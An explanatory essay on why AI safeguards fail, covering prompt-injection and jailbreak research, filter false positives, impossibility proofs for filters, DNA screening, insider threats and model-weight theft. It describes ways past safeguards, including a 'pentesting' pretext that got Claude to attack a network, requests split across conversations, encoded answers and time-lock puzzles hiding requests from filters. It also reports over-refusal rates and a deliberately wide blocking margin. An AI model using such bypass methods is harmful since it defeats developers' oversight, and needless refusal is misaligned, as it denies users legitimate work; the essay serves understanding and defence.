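Some defences did reduce the success rate. Spotlighting and PIGuard brought it down to about half on GPT-5 Mini, within the limit of 800 queries per target. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger search would overcome this too, but they did not run one. They also gave the search each classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker may not be able to see. They were testing whether the defences could be broken, so the percentages don't measure how much effort an attacker would need. Still, the attacks seem to take little effort. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries was between 13 and 110.

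People did better than the automated search. More than 500 took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes, and at least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attacked, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The comparison favours the people, because there were often hundreds of them against one run of the search, but the best individual who tried all 29 still succeeded in 75 per cent. Most submissions failed. In one challenge against GPT-5 Mini, only 0.2 per cent succeeded, but at that rate 500 independent submissions have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one success.

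A later test suggests that an attack may not have to be adaptive, as long as it is new. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) put misleading pop-ups on copies of real websites to try to make AI agents log in, grant a permission or download a file. Several defences stopped almost all of an older set of pop-ups that openly stated their malicious purpose. Most of the same defences failed at least 87 per cent of the time against new pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices, before the attacker had adapted to the defences. Adaptation raised the average failure rate to about 92 per cent. It made the most difference against a detector called SnapGuard, which on one type of agent let through 16 per cent of the new pop-ups before adaptation and 81 per cent after. The agents ran on a small open-weight model, so the figures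 are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems.

Those systems have improved. In the test that Schneier describes, attacks on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded within fifteen attempts only 2 per cent of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to Anthropic, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Schneier still thinks prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

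### The intruder's dilemma

Once an attacker is inside a monitored system, the asymmetry can reverse, because the defender needs only one good alert from any of the sensors the intruder has to avoid. Security practitioners call this the *intruder's dilemma*. If a theft takes ten steps and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of raising an alarm, the thief gets through unnoticed only 11 per cent of the time. As at Y-12, the alarm is useful only if somebody investigates it in time.

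Monitoring also makes it dangerous to keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads with probability d to the defender stopping the attacker for good. The chance of succeeding first is

p ÷ (p + d − pd)

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and there is no monitoring, a patient attacker eventually succeeds. If the defender catches 5 per cent of failed attempts and blocks the attacker once caught, the attacker's overall chance of success falls to 17 per cent. But if the attacker can return under new names, using ten identities raises that chance to 84 per cent.

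This reply applies well to the theft of model weights, because the thief usually has to move through a company's network, find the files and copy out a very large amount of data. It also applies to some misuse of hosted models, because the developer can see the requests. It is weaker when one answer is enough to do the harm, because the attacker already has the answer by the time an alert is raised. It fails for open-weight models, which attackers can test on their own computers with nobody watching.

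Attackers can practise on one model and attack another. Zhang and colleagues tested pop-ups tuned against one model on two others, without further changes. The pop-ups worked, on average, between 84 and 95 per cent of the time. An attacker who practises in private may make only one attempt that the defender can see.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

With *formal verification*, engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code meets it, instead of searching for bugs. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose developers completed such a proof in 2009. If the proof is right, Paddy will never find a place where the code departs from the specification. He can still look for mistakes in the specification, or for flaws in the hardware and other things the proof relies on.

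seL4 has about 8,700 lines of C code, roughly one four-thousandth of the size of Windows 2000, and a proof for anything much larger is extremely laborious. A less demanding option is a programming language that rules out a whole class of mistakes. According to Williams-King and colleagues, about 70 per cent of reported software vulnerabilities involve unsafe handling of memory, which languages such as Rust largely prevent.

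Companies can use both methods on the software that stores a model's weights or controls what an agent is allowed to do. Neither can yet show that a language model will refuse harmful requests, because nobody has specified exactly what counts as a harmful answer. Another obstacle, according to Williams-King and colleagues, is that a language model receives its developer's instructions and the user's text as one continuous input, whereas secure software separates instructions from data. They report that for 22 months, users could override the developer's instructions to OpenAI's models with a single stock phrase.

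Some designs restore part of the separation by having the agent plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted material, so instructions hidden on a web page cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their experiments because most of their attacks were bound to fail against them. But these designs also make the agent less useful. According to published figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues quote, one such system, CaMeL, stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed only 54 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 83 per cent for an undefended agent. The designs also do nothing about jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

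Even a simple fixed rule can be hard to bypass. Deep and colleagues tested a program that blocked any reply containing text from the developer's confidential instructions, and recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks. But they checked for leaks by searching for much the same strings that the program blocked, so both the program and the check could have missed a secret leaked in an altered form.

### Defenders who search at scale

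Even Brian's 10 million hours of testing covered only a small part of the search. AI could give both sides far more hours, and in Anderson's model this favours the defender. Suppose it multiplies everyone's testing by a thousand, and Brian gets a year to find and fix bugs before the product goes on sale. His 10 billion hours leave about 45 of the million bugs. Paddy now has a million hours a year, but with so few bugs left, he can expect to find one only every 22 years.

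That result depends on someone fixing nearly a million bugs, and in Anderson's story, Microsoft has long since stopped reading Brian's reports. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) also warns that a repair that stops the original attack may fail against the next one. In its tests on unpublished software flaws, whether AI systems were better at attack or repair varied with the system and the type of flaw. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) expects attackers to gain more, because automated attempts cost so little that they are profitable even when most of them fail, and it concludes that defenders need agents that can attack.

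Developers can search their own AI models for flaws in the same way. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents started from a library of published methods for attacking language models and devised new ones that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. The paper proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum test for any new defence. The methods require access to the model's internal workings. A model's developer always has this access, but outsiders have it only if the weights are public or stolen, so defenders have an advantage with hosted models.

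Known jailbreaks are harder to remove than bugs in code, however. A programmer can delete a faulty line, but a jailbreak is one of an enormous number of possible wordings. Three of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had trained models on known attacks. More searching gives a developer a better estimate of how hard the model is to break, but not the assurance that Brian gets as his list of bugs shrinks.

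## Why filters cannot cleanly separate harmful from legitimate use

Even if nobody could trick a filter, its developer would still have to decide which requests to block. Suppose someone gives an AI model some code and asks it to find the security flaws. They may own the code and want to repair it, or they may want to break into the computers that run it. The request is the same in both cases, and so is the most useful answer. Specialists call a capability like this *dual-use*.

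A filter can examine the request and the answer, but not the user's purpose. Users can state a purpose, but they can easily lie. The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026) describes how researchers at the security firm LayerX got Anthropic's model Claude to attack a computer network. They told Claude they were "pentesting", which means testing a network's defences with a simulated attack. LayerX reported the loophole to Anthropic, which had not closed it weeks later. Closing it might stop some criminals, but it could also stop companies from testing their own networks.

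### Missed harm and false positives

A classifier typically gives each request a score for how harmful it looks, and the developer sets a threshold above which the filter blocks the request. Lowering the threshold stops more harmful requests but also produces more *false positives*, which are legitimate requests that the filter blocks.

Many harmless requests look alarming. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a question about Harry Potter's criminal history and a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for. The paper's detector uses the model's internal states as well as the words. On a small open-weight model, it caught 95 per cent of jailbreaks while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of such alarming but harmless prompts and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. That is good for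 a research prototype, but a commercial service that blocked one in twenty ordinary requests would soon lose customers.

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of tests on weapons, terrorism and crime, measures both kinds of error by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. The risk score is the average percentage of an expert's checklist of dangerous content that appeared in a model's answers. These are the results for five models from 2024 and 2025.

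| Model | Risk score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet disclosed the least but refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests, while DeepSeek R1 disclosed the most and refused almost none. But Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than Claude Opus 4 on both measures, so a developer can sometimes reduce both errors by building a better system. Moving the threshold on an existing system reduces one error only by increasing the other.

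### When harmful requests are rare

A filter with very low error rates can still be wrong about nearly everything it flags. Suppose one request in 100,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of legitimate ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 99 of them. It also flags about 10,000 legitimate requests. Of the roughly 10,100 flagged requests, just under 1 per cent are harmful.

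In general, the harmful share of flagged requests is

h × c ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where h is the share of all requests that are harmful, c is the share of harmful requests that the filter catches, and f is the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly flags. The result depends heavily on h. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, about half the flags would be correct, and if one in 100 were harmful, 91 per cent would be. With one in 100,000, the developer would have to cut false positives a hundredfold, to 0.001 per cent, before half the flags were correct.

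The harm from false flags depends on what happens next. If the system only declines to answer, one legitimate request in a thousand fails, which most users would hardly notice. If the company closes the account or calls the police, it wrongs about a hundred people for every real offender. Human review is also slow, since checking 10,100 flagged requests at five minutes each would take about 840 hours.

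False positives can also be concentrated in one group of users, which the average rate does not show. Suppose the filter blocks 0.1 per cent of all legitimate requests, and 1 per cent of legitimate requests concern computer security. If all the false positives are security requests, because these look the most suspicious, the filter blocks 10 per cent of legitimate security requests.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

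Anthropic had to make these choices for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking abilities that it released to the public in June 2026. In a post on the model's safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. In the table, an *exploit* is code that uses a flaw to attack a system.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | block |
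| High-risk dual use | penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | allow many, but block "a large fraction" |
| Benign | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | allow, apart from mistakes |

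Searching for flaws appears in two of these categories. The boundary between them depends on *capability gain*, which is what the answer would give an attacker beyond what other tools already provide. If many other models can find a flaw, Anthropic prefers to let Fable 5 find it too, because refusing would hardly slow an attacker and would hinder the people who want to fix it. A developer can test capability gain, unlike the user's purpose. But the boundary shifts whenever a competitor releases a better model, and a classifier with only the request as input must estimate how obscure a flaw will turn out to be.

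The classifiers are also designed to block many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a *safety margin*. Because a request has to look clearly safe to get through, the filter misses fewer dangerous ones. The margin also means that a jailbreak that only slightly tricks the classifier may produce an answer Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway, leaving the user no closer to a working attack.

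Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, expecting this to frustrate users. Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards by prompting the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The episode led to the model's suspension for more than two weeks. Anthropic reported that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

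Anthropic does not give a false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot work out how much legitimate work the wider margin blocks. But when the classifiers block a request, the system tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a programmer with an ordinary bug still gets an answer. Blocking does the most harm to defenders who need the stronger model to find a difficult flaw before an attacker does.

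### Proofs that no filter is perfect

Computer scientists have proved that certain kinds of perfect filter cannot exist. The oldest of these results concerns computer viruses, which are programs that copy themselves into other programs. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, supposes that a perfect virus detector exists. An attacker could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other files if the detector classes it as harmless, and does nothing if the detector classes it as a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one is impossible, which makes virus detection *undecidable* in technical terms.

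Cohen's definition of a virus also covers a compiler that compiles a new version of itself, which programmers use for ordinary work. Watching what a program does therefore isn't enough to tell whether it is malicious, because legitimate programs do the same things.

The proof assumes that a detector must always finish and must be right about every program. Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could avoid all false positives by flagging nothing, or all misses by flagging everything. The proof only rules out a detector that avoids both. The proof also assumes a computer with unlimited memory. In principle, a detector could run a program on a real computer until it either stopped or repeated an earlier state. But even 16 kilobytes of memory has 2¹³¹⁰⁷² states, so nobody could carry out this check.

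Cohen accepted that any particular virus can be detected, and that an attacker who knows the detector can write a virus that evades it. He suggested tolerating some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, extend this reasoning to language models. Models write programs, so a filter that tries to judge what those programs will do faces Cohen's difficulty. They add a theorem about filters that check only the model's answers. If the user can ask the model to encode its answer in any way the user chooses, any innocent-looking answer could be a forbidden one in disguise. A filter that must stop forbidden answers in every possible encoding has to block everything, and otherwise it might as well allow everything.

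This theorem assumes that the model can follow any instructions for encoding its answer and that the filter doesn't know which code the user has in mind. A filter that also reads the user's request can block requests for coded answers, and Glukhov and colleagues concede that their theorem doesn't cover filters that check both the request and the answer. The theorem also requires the filter to be certain that an answer contains no coded message, even though an answer that reads like a soup recipe is almost always just a recipe.

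The most practical argument is that harm can be assembled from harmless parts. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that an attacker can demand payment, but its separate functions can all have ordinary uses. Someone could request each function in a different conversation and combine them afterwards. A filter that judges one conversation at a time has no reason to block any of these requests. An AI developer can compare a user's conversations, but the user may have several accounts or get some of the parts elsewhere.

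The attacker has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Glukhov and colleagues note that a model that will print any letter of the alphabet gives nothing new to someone who must already know the whole text to put the letters in order. The method is therefore likely to save an expert some time but help a novice much less, because a novice needs the overall plan more than the individual parts.

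*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that a filter weaker than the model it guards can be bypassed. Developers usually prefer small filters, because checking every request with a second model of the same size would roughly double the computation. The proof uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to make but take a fixed amount of computation to solve, and using many computers at once does not speed this up. An attacker hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an ordinary prompt. The model runs long enough to solve the puzzle and follow the hidden request, but the filter does not run long enough to solve it, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one.

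This result requires that time-lock puzzles exist, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. It also requires a model that looks for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions in them. Ball and colleagues described such a model in theory. They admit that its behaviour is contrived, but argue that weaknesses which first seemed artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network in 2016.

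They prove a similar result for filters that check answers, and this one holds even if the filter is more powerful than the model. For the proof, they construct both the model and the standard of harm so that harm depends on a hidden feature of the answer that no efficient filter can detect. They conclude that external filters alone cannot make a model safe. The theorems don't cover detectors that read the model's internal states, like the one Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested, so they don't establish whether such detectors work.

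These proofs show that a filter will make mistakes in some circumstances, but not how common the mistakes are or how much work an attacker must do to find one, so they don't rule out useful filtering. Encryption can also fail, since a thief might guess the key, but its users can calculate how unlikely that is. Developers of AI filters have to estimate by testing how much work an attack takes.

### Screening orders for DNA

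Companies that make DNA to order face the same problem as AI developers. Researchers buy synthetic genes for medicine and biotechnology, but some genes carry the instructions for toxins or parts of viruses. *Beyond sequence similarity* explains that screening software compares each order with a database of dangerous sequences and flags it if the best match is one of them. But safety depends on what the resulting protein does, and similarity is only a rough guide to that. Screening can therefore flag harmless genes from a dangerous organism and miss a dangerous gene that looks unfamiliar.

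AI tools that design proteins have made the second error more likely, because they can propose proteins with a familiar shape but an unfamiliar sequence. In a 2023 pilot with variants of a single toxin, ricin, nearly all the potentially harmful sequences got past screening at four DNA companies, according to The Tech (2025).

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Science, 2025) reports a much larger test, which the Microsoft-led team behind the pilot ran with screening companies. The team generated about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the proteins in their original form but missed many of the redesigned versions. Results varied greatly between the four programs, and the weakest missed more than 75 per cent. According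 to an account in Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race*, two did fairly well, one was mixed and one let most of the designs through.

The makers of three of the programs then updated them. After the patch, the software flagged 97 per cent of the redesigned versions, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*. The team made none of the proteins, so many of the remaining 3 per cent may not function. Later laboratory work with harmless proteins suggested that it is hard with current design tools to change a sequence enough to evade the updated software while keeping the protein working.

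A high detection rate is less impressive if the software also flags harmless orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative* cites a study of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34 per cent of results wrongly indicated a similarity to dangerous sequences. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four patched programs on short fragments of redesigned genes. Two performed well on fragments as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), the length that a US government framework recommends tools handle by October 2026. Of the other two, one missed many dangerous fragments and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

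A buyer can split an order for genetic material into fragments, much as a user can split a request to a language model. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports a test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments that together covered the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Of 38 suppliers, 36 shipped them, including 12 of the 13 that belonged to the industry's screening consortium.

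Better software may not solve this, because dangerous and harmless genes can share short fragments. Wittmann and colleagues expect that judging such fragments reliably will probably require information about the customer and other orders. DNA suppliers can use this information more easily than AI developers, because they ship a physical product to an address and can check the buyer first, while a chatbot's users expect an answer in seconds.

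## Insiders, stolen credentials and theft

A barrier has to let some people through to be useful. Bank managers need to open the vault, and an AI developer's engineers need to load a model's weights onto the computers that run it. An attacker who can't break the barrier can therefore recruit, trick, force or impersonate someone who is allowed through.

Suppose breaking into a company's network from outside costs $100,000, bribing an employee costs $200,000 and getting in through a supplier costs $500,000. The company then strengthens its network until a break-in costs $10 million. An attacker who knows this will bribe the employee instead. Making the network a hundred times more expensive to break into has therefore only doubled the work factor, which is the cost of the cheapest attack. The attacker does risk the employee reporting the offer to the police.

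### Routes through a strong barrier

Walls, firewalls and customer checks do not stop an insider who already has access. Peter Williams was a general manager at a US defence contractor that sold hacking tools only to the US government and certain allies. According to US authorities, he sold some of the tools to a Russian broker, which the US sanctioned in February 2026 (National Law Review, *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*). The contractor's restrictions on who could buy did not prevent this, because the broker did not have to buy from the contractor.

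A stolen credential, such as a password or an access card, gives an outsider an insider's access. The computer checks only the credential, so it logs the thief in and decrypts files as it would for the owner. In 2021 criminals got into the network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. The company shut its pipeline for several days and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

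Companies also give their suppliers' software and staff access to their systems. In 2020 hackers whom the US government identified as Russian spies hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and around 18,000 customers installed it. Because the update did come from SolarWinds, checking its source would not have revealed the malicious code.

Someone who steals a protected technology escapes every safeguard its owner operates around it, including guards, filters and usage policies. The engineer A. Q. Khan did this when he took centrifuge designs from his job in the Netherlands to Pakistan.

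### Fuchs, the anthrax letters and Snowden

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, worked on the British and American atomic bomb projects and spied for the Soviet Union from 1941. At Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, the US Army fenced the site, guarded the gates and censored the mail. None of this stopped Fuchs, who had a valid badge, from memorising his own work and passing it on during trips outside. Background checks failed too, because Britain's security service cleared him more than once despite a report that he was a communist, and the Americans relied on the British assurance. The army had also wanted to confine each scientist to his own part of the project, but the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on open discussion to speed up the work. Investigators identified Fuchs only after American codebreakers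 read old Soviet telegrams. By the time he confessed, in January 1950, the Soviet Union had tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb.

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught the disease and five died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory. Bunn and Sagan (2014) accept this in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, and believe he wanted to revive interest in the anthrax threat and in his own vaccine work, not to kill many people. The laboratory's locks and access cards kept outsiders away from the spores, but Ivins could work with them alone at night. The entry records showed unusually long night shifts before the letters went out, and nobody questioned them at the time. The attribution is still disputed, and no court tested the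 evidence because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and some of his colleagues doubted that he could have prepared them unnoticed. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million.

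Edward Snowden was a contract system administrator in Hawaii for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. In 2013 he gave journalists a large collection of secret documents to expose surveillance programmes he considered unlawful. An appeals court later ruled one of them illegal. The NSA protected its documents with background checks, passwords, limits on who could read what and a network separate from the internet. But administrators move files between systems as part of their job, so Snowden had much wider access than an ordinary analyst and his copying looked like routine work. The agency had software to detect such copying, but reportedly had not yet installed it at the Hawaii site. US investigators estimated that he took about 1.5 million documents, a figure he and his supporters dispute.

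### Why organisations miss insiders

Bunn and Sagan report in their guide for managers of nuclear sites that insiders committed or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant in 1992, had been a trusted employee for many years, so a check when the plant hired him would probably have found nothing. Guards can be insiders too, and they committed 41 per cent of the insider thefts in one database covering guarded non-nuclear sites.

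Loyal employees are also a risk if criminals can coerce them. The vault at Northern Bank in Northern Ireland opened only if two managers worked together. In 2004 thieves took the families of two managers hostage and left with £26 million. Prosecutors later accused one of the two managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. Conspiracies between insiders also defeat the safeguard of requiring two people to act together. Such conspiracies made up about 10 per cent of the crimes in one database, yet none of the nuclear security experts in a survey that Bunn and Sagan cite considered them highly credible.

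Warning signs are often visible in hindsight. In a study of computer sabotage by insiders, 97 per cent of the culprits had already worried a supervisor or colleague. They would still have been hard to pick out in advance, because saboteurs, like harmful requests to an AI model, are rare. If one employee in 10,000 is a future saboteur and 5 per cent of the others also worry somebody, only about one in 500 of the employees who cause concern is a saboteur. Employers can talk to all of them, but many don't. Before Major Nidal Hasan shot 13 people dead at Fort Hood in 2009, he had defended suicide bombing to colleagues for years, but every official evaluation of him was positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, and his colleagues knew that he would soon move to another base.

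Insiders also know how the safeguards work in practice. Robert Hanssen, an FBI analyst who spied for Russia, searched the bureau's own database to see whether anyone was investigating him. At a Russian nuclear institute that Bunn visited, staff switched off the more sensitive of two radiation detectors every Thursday because work next door kept triggering it, so any employee planning a theft would have known when detection was weaker.

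Managers may not learn about such habits from tests if the people they test have a stake in the result. The contractor guarding the Y-12 uranium site earned $2.2 million in bonuses for its performance in mock attacks. Investigators then found that its managers had told the guards up to three weeks in advance which buildings the attackers would target. Bunn and Sagan deliberately collected failures, so their cases show how safeguards against insiders fail but not how often they succeed.

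### Stealing a model's weights

RAND calls model weights the "crown jewels" of an AI developer's work because they result from large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief gets the weights without making those investments and can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The developer still has its own copy, so it may not notice the theft. Even if it does, it can't get the stolen copy back. The thief still has to pay for the chips to run the model and doesn't automatically learn how to build the next one. Stolen weights also lose value as better models appear.

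RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* identifies 38 ways to attack model weights, according to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report defines five security levels to match its five classes of attacker.

| Security level | Should probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
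| SL3 | criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading cyber powers |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable cyber powers |

Developers publish little about which security level (SL) they have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker, an outsider, guesses that most leading developers have roughly completed SL2 and are moving towards SL3, and that a few may be starting on SL4.

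When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that its security should stop criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and most employees. It made no such claim about states that target the company specifically, or about sophisticated insiders with lasting access to the systems that process the weights, so it promised less than SL3 on insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised the same year, recommends SL2 for several dangerous capabilities and SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but these are targets rather than claims about whom the company can stop today.

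### Linwei Ding at Google

The best-documented theft from a leading AI developer involved chip and software designs, not weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, worked on software for the data centres that train AI models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), Google limited sensitive documents to employees who needed them, logged file transfers and compared the location of each login with the employee's door-badge scans. Ding had access because he needed the documents for his job. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account. He first changed their format, which helped him avoid immediate detection. While he was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his American office to make it look as if he was at work.

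Google noticed a later upload in December 2023. Ding signed a statement saying he had deleted everything but did not mention the earlier files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched its records and found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before. The FBI carried out a search the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket. Google had been collecting the evidence since the first upload but, like the guards at Y-12, had not acted on it.

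Ding's lawyer argued at trial that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets and that prosecutors were turning Google's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge let the trade-secret convictions stand but overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

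The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September to about a year in prison, although each trade-secret count carried up to ten years, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding's lawyers said that his start-up was defunct, his career was over and he might have to leave the country, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies connected to him, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

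### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos

An attacker can also use a restricted model without stealing it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of companies and non-profits. Within days a handful of other people were using it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where to find the model using information that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training. According to Tom's Hardware, the contractor's employee then gave colleagues access to the model.

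The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. According to eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". If Bloomberg's account is right, the group combined an insider, a supplier and information from an earlier theft. Anthropic's customer vetting did not stop the group, because it never applied to be a customer.

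### What the countermeasures cost

The main defences against insiders are old. The *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended extra caution with system administrators eight years before Snowden's disclosures. It also recommended dividing sensitive tasks between people and applying *least privilege*, giving each person only the access the job requires. These measures slow work, which matters to companies racing to release the next model. According to *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a briefing by a funder of such work, AI companies' security teams want more security but try to avoid slowing development. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into requirements, also treats productivity as a design goal.

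A two-person rule requires a second employee to approve a sensitive action. Suppose 200 engineers each need access to an AI model's weights five times a day, and each request takes ten minutes of waiting and two minutes of a colleague's time. The company loses 200 working hours a day, equivalent to 25 full-time employees. Colleagues who face a thousand requests a day will also soon approve them without reading them. If the company builds tools that let engineers run experiments without handling the weights directly, and requests fall to 50 a day, it loses only ten hours a day and approvers have time to think about each request. The tools are expensive to build, but the company has to build them only once.

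Under a two-person rule, an insider needs an accomplice to steal model weights. If one employee in 1,000 would steal them, the chance that two randomly chosen employees would both do so is one in a million. The real risk is higher because conspirators choose each other, and criminals can coerce two people at once, as they did in the Northern Bank robbery. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA introduced a two-person rule for administrators and announced that it would cut their number by about 90 per cent, mostly through automation. Having fewer people with access also leaves an attacker with fewer to recruit.

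Least privilege disrupts little work when it applies to the weights, because few people need to copy them. It slows research much more, for the reason Oppenheimer gave at Los Alamos. An engineer who can't read another team's code may spend a month solving a problem that the other team has already solved. RAND's 2026 study of protecting research insights found that they are harder to guard than weights, because they are spread across an organisation and can leak through conversations or a glance at a screen. A stricter version of the rule also wouldn't have stopped Ding from taking files that he needed for his work.

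Limits on outgoing data slow the theft of a model's weights because the weights are so large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second can send in about 13 minutes. The computers that serve customers need to send far less. Ten million answers a day, at 3 kilobytes each, total 30 gigabytes. If the company caps outgoing data at 30 gigabytes a day, a thief who uses the whole allowance needs 33 days to remove the weights. A thief who uses only 1 per cent of it to avoid notice needs about nine years, although compressing the weights would shorten this.

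Anthropic announced preliminary limits of this kind in 2025. They hardly inconvenience customers, but they burden researchers who need to move whole models between data centres more heavily, and every exception made for those researchers creates another route for theft. The limits also do little to protect documents. Prosecutors said at trial that Ding stole more than two thousand pages, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. Even if those pages filled 100 megabytes, they would pass through the same connection in about five minutes.

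## How one successful break spreads to everyone

Breaking a safeguard on information may take an expert, but once someone has done it, other people need only a copy of the result. Alfred Hobbs spent fifty-one hours opening the Bramah lock, and a burglar who read about it in the newspaper still couldn't open one, because he didn't have Hobbs's skill. If Hobbs had broken the encryption on a film instead, he could have put an unprotected copy online, and nobody else would have needed his skill to watch it.

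In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two Microsoft colleagues worked out what this means for sellers of information. They wrote that copying physical objects in small numbers was usually uneconomic, and that police and courts could stop people who copied them in large numbers. Computers and fast connections removed the economic barrier to small-scale copying and made large-scale copying harder to police.

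Someone who uses another person's break needs only the few minutes a download takes, and is almost certain to succeed. A person who stands to gain only a few dollars would never have developed the original attack, but can easily spare the time to copy it.

### The time to the first break

Suppose N people independently try to break the same barrier, and each succeeds at an average rate of λ breaks a year. The chance that a particular person has not succeeded after t years is e^(−λt), so the chance that nobody has is e^(−Nλt). Together they are equivalent to one person working N times as fast, and the expected time to the first break is

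1 ÷ (Nλ)

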